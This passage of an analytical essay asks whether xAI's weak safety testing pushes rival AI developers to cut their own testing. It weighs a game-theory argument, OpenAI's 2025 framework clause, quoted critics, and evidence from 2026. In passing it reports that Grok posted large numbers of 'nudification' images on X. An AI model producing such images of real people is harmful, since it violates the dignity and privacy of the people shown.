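Critics of xAI worry that its example will make other companies less careful. If proper testing delays a model by a month, a developer that skips it gains a month's lead over an equally good rival that tests, and avoids falling a month behind one that doesn't. Each developer is therefore better off skipping the tests whatever the other does, but when both skip them, neither gains a lead and the public gets two less safe models. This reasoning holds only if a month's lead outweighs the lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff that skipping the tests may bring.

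When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. One developer's weak safeguards could therefore lower standards at another, although OpenAI is not known to have used the clause because of Grok.

David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that most companies used to stop people from making realistic images of real people but were now loosening those limits. He said they were doing so because they needed to show that their audiences were growing and would pay. Branch made a similar argument about government contracts, warning that other suppliers may conclude that "political influence can substitute for safety performance". Both arguments are reasonable, but neither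 Harris nor Branch identifies a company that cut its safety work because of xAI.

The leading developers' conduct in autumn 2026 is evidence against a general race to the bottom. Although xAI's record was well known by then, OpenAI shelved a model that fell short in alignment tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators much closer access. They also had little reason to copy a company that was behind them, since a leader worries most about its closest rival, and a smaller safety team saves a tiny amount compared with the cost of computing power. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development, but competition among those companies could explain that without xAI's influence.

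A scandal can also raise standards. The European ban on "nudification" tools took effect 11 months after Grok posted large numbers of such images on X, and it applies to all companies. xAI has probably put little pressure on its rivals to cut their tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because skipping those tests wins few customers. The pressure to loosen limits on sexual content and companions is likely stronger, because a permissive feature can attract users within days, while lawsuits take years.
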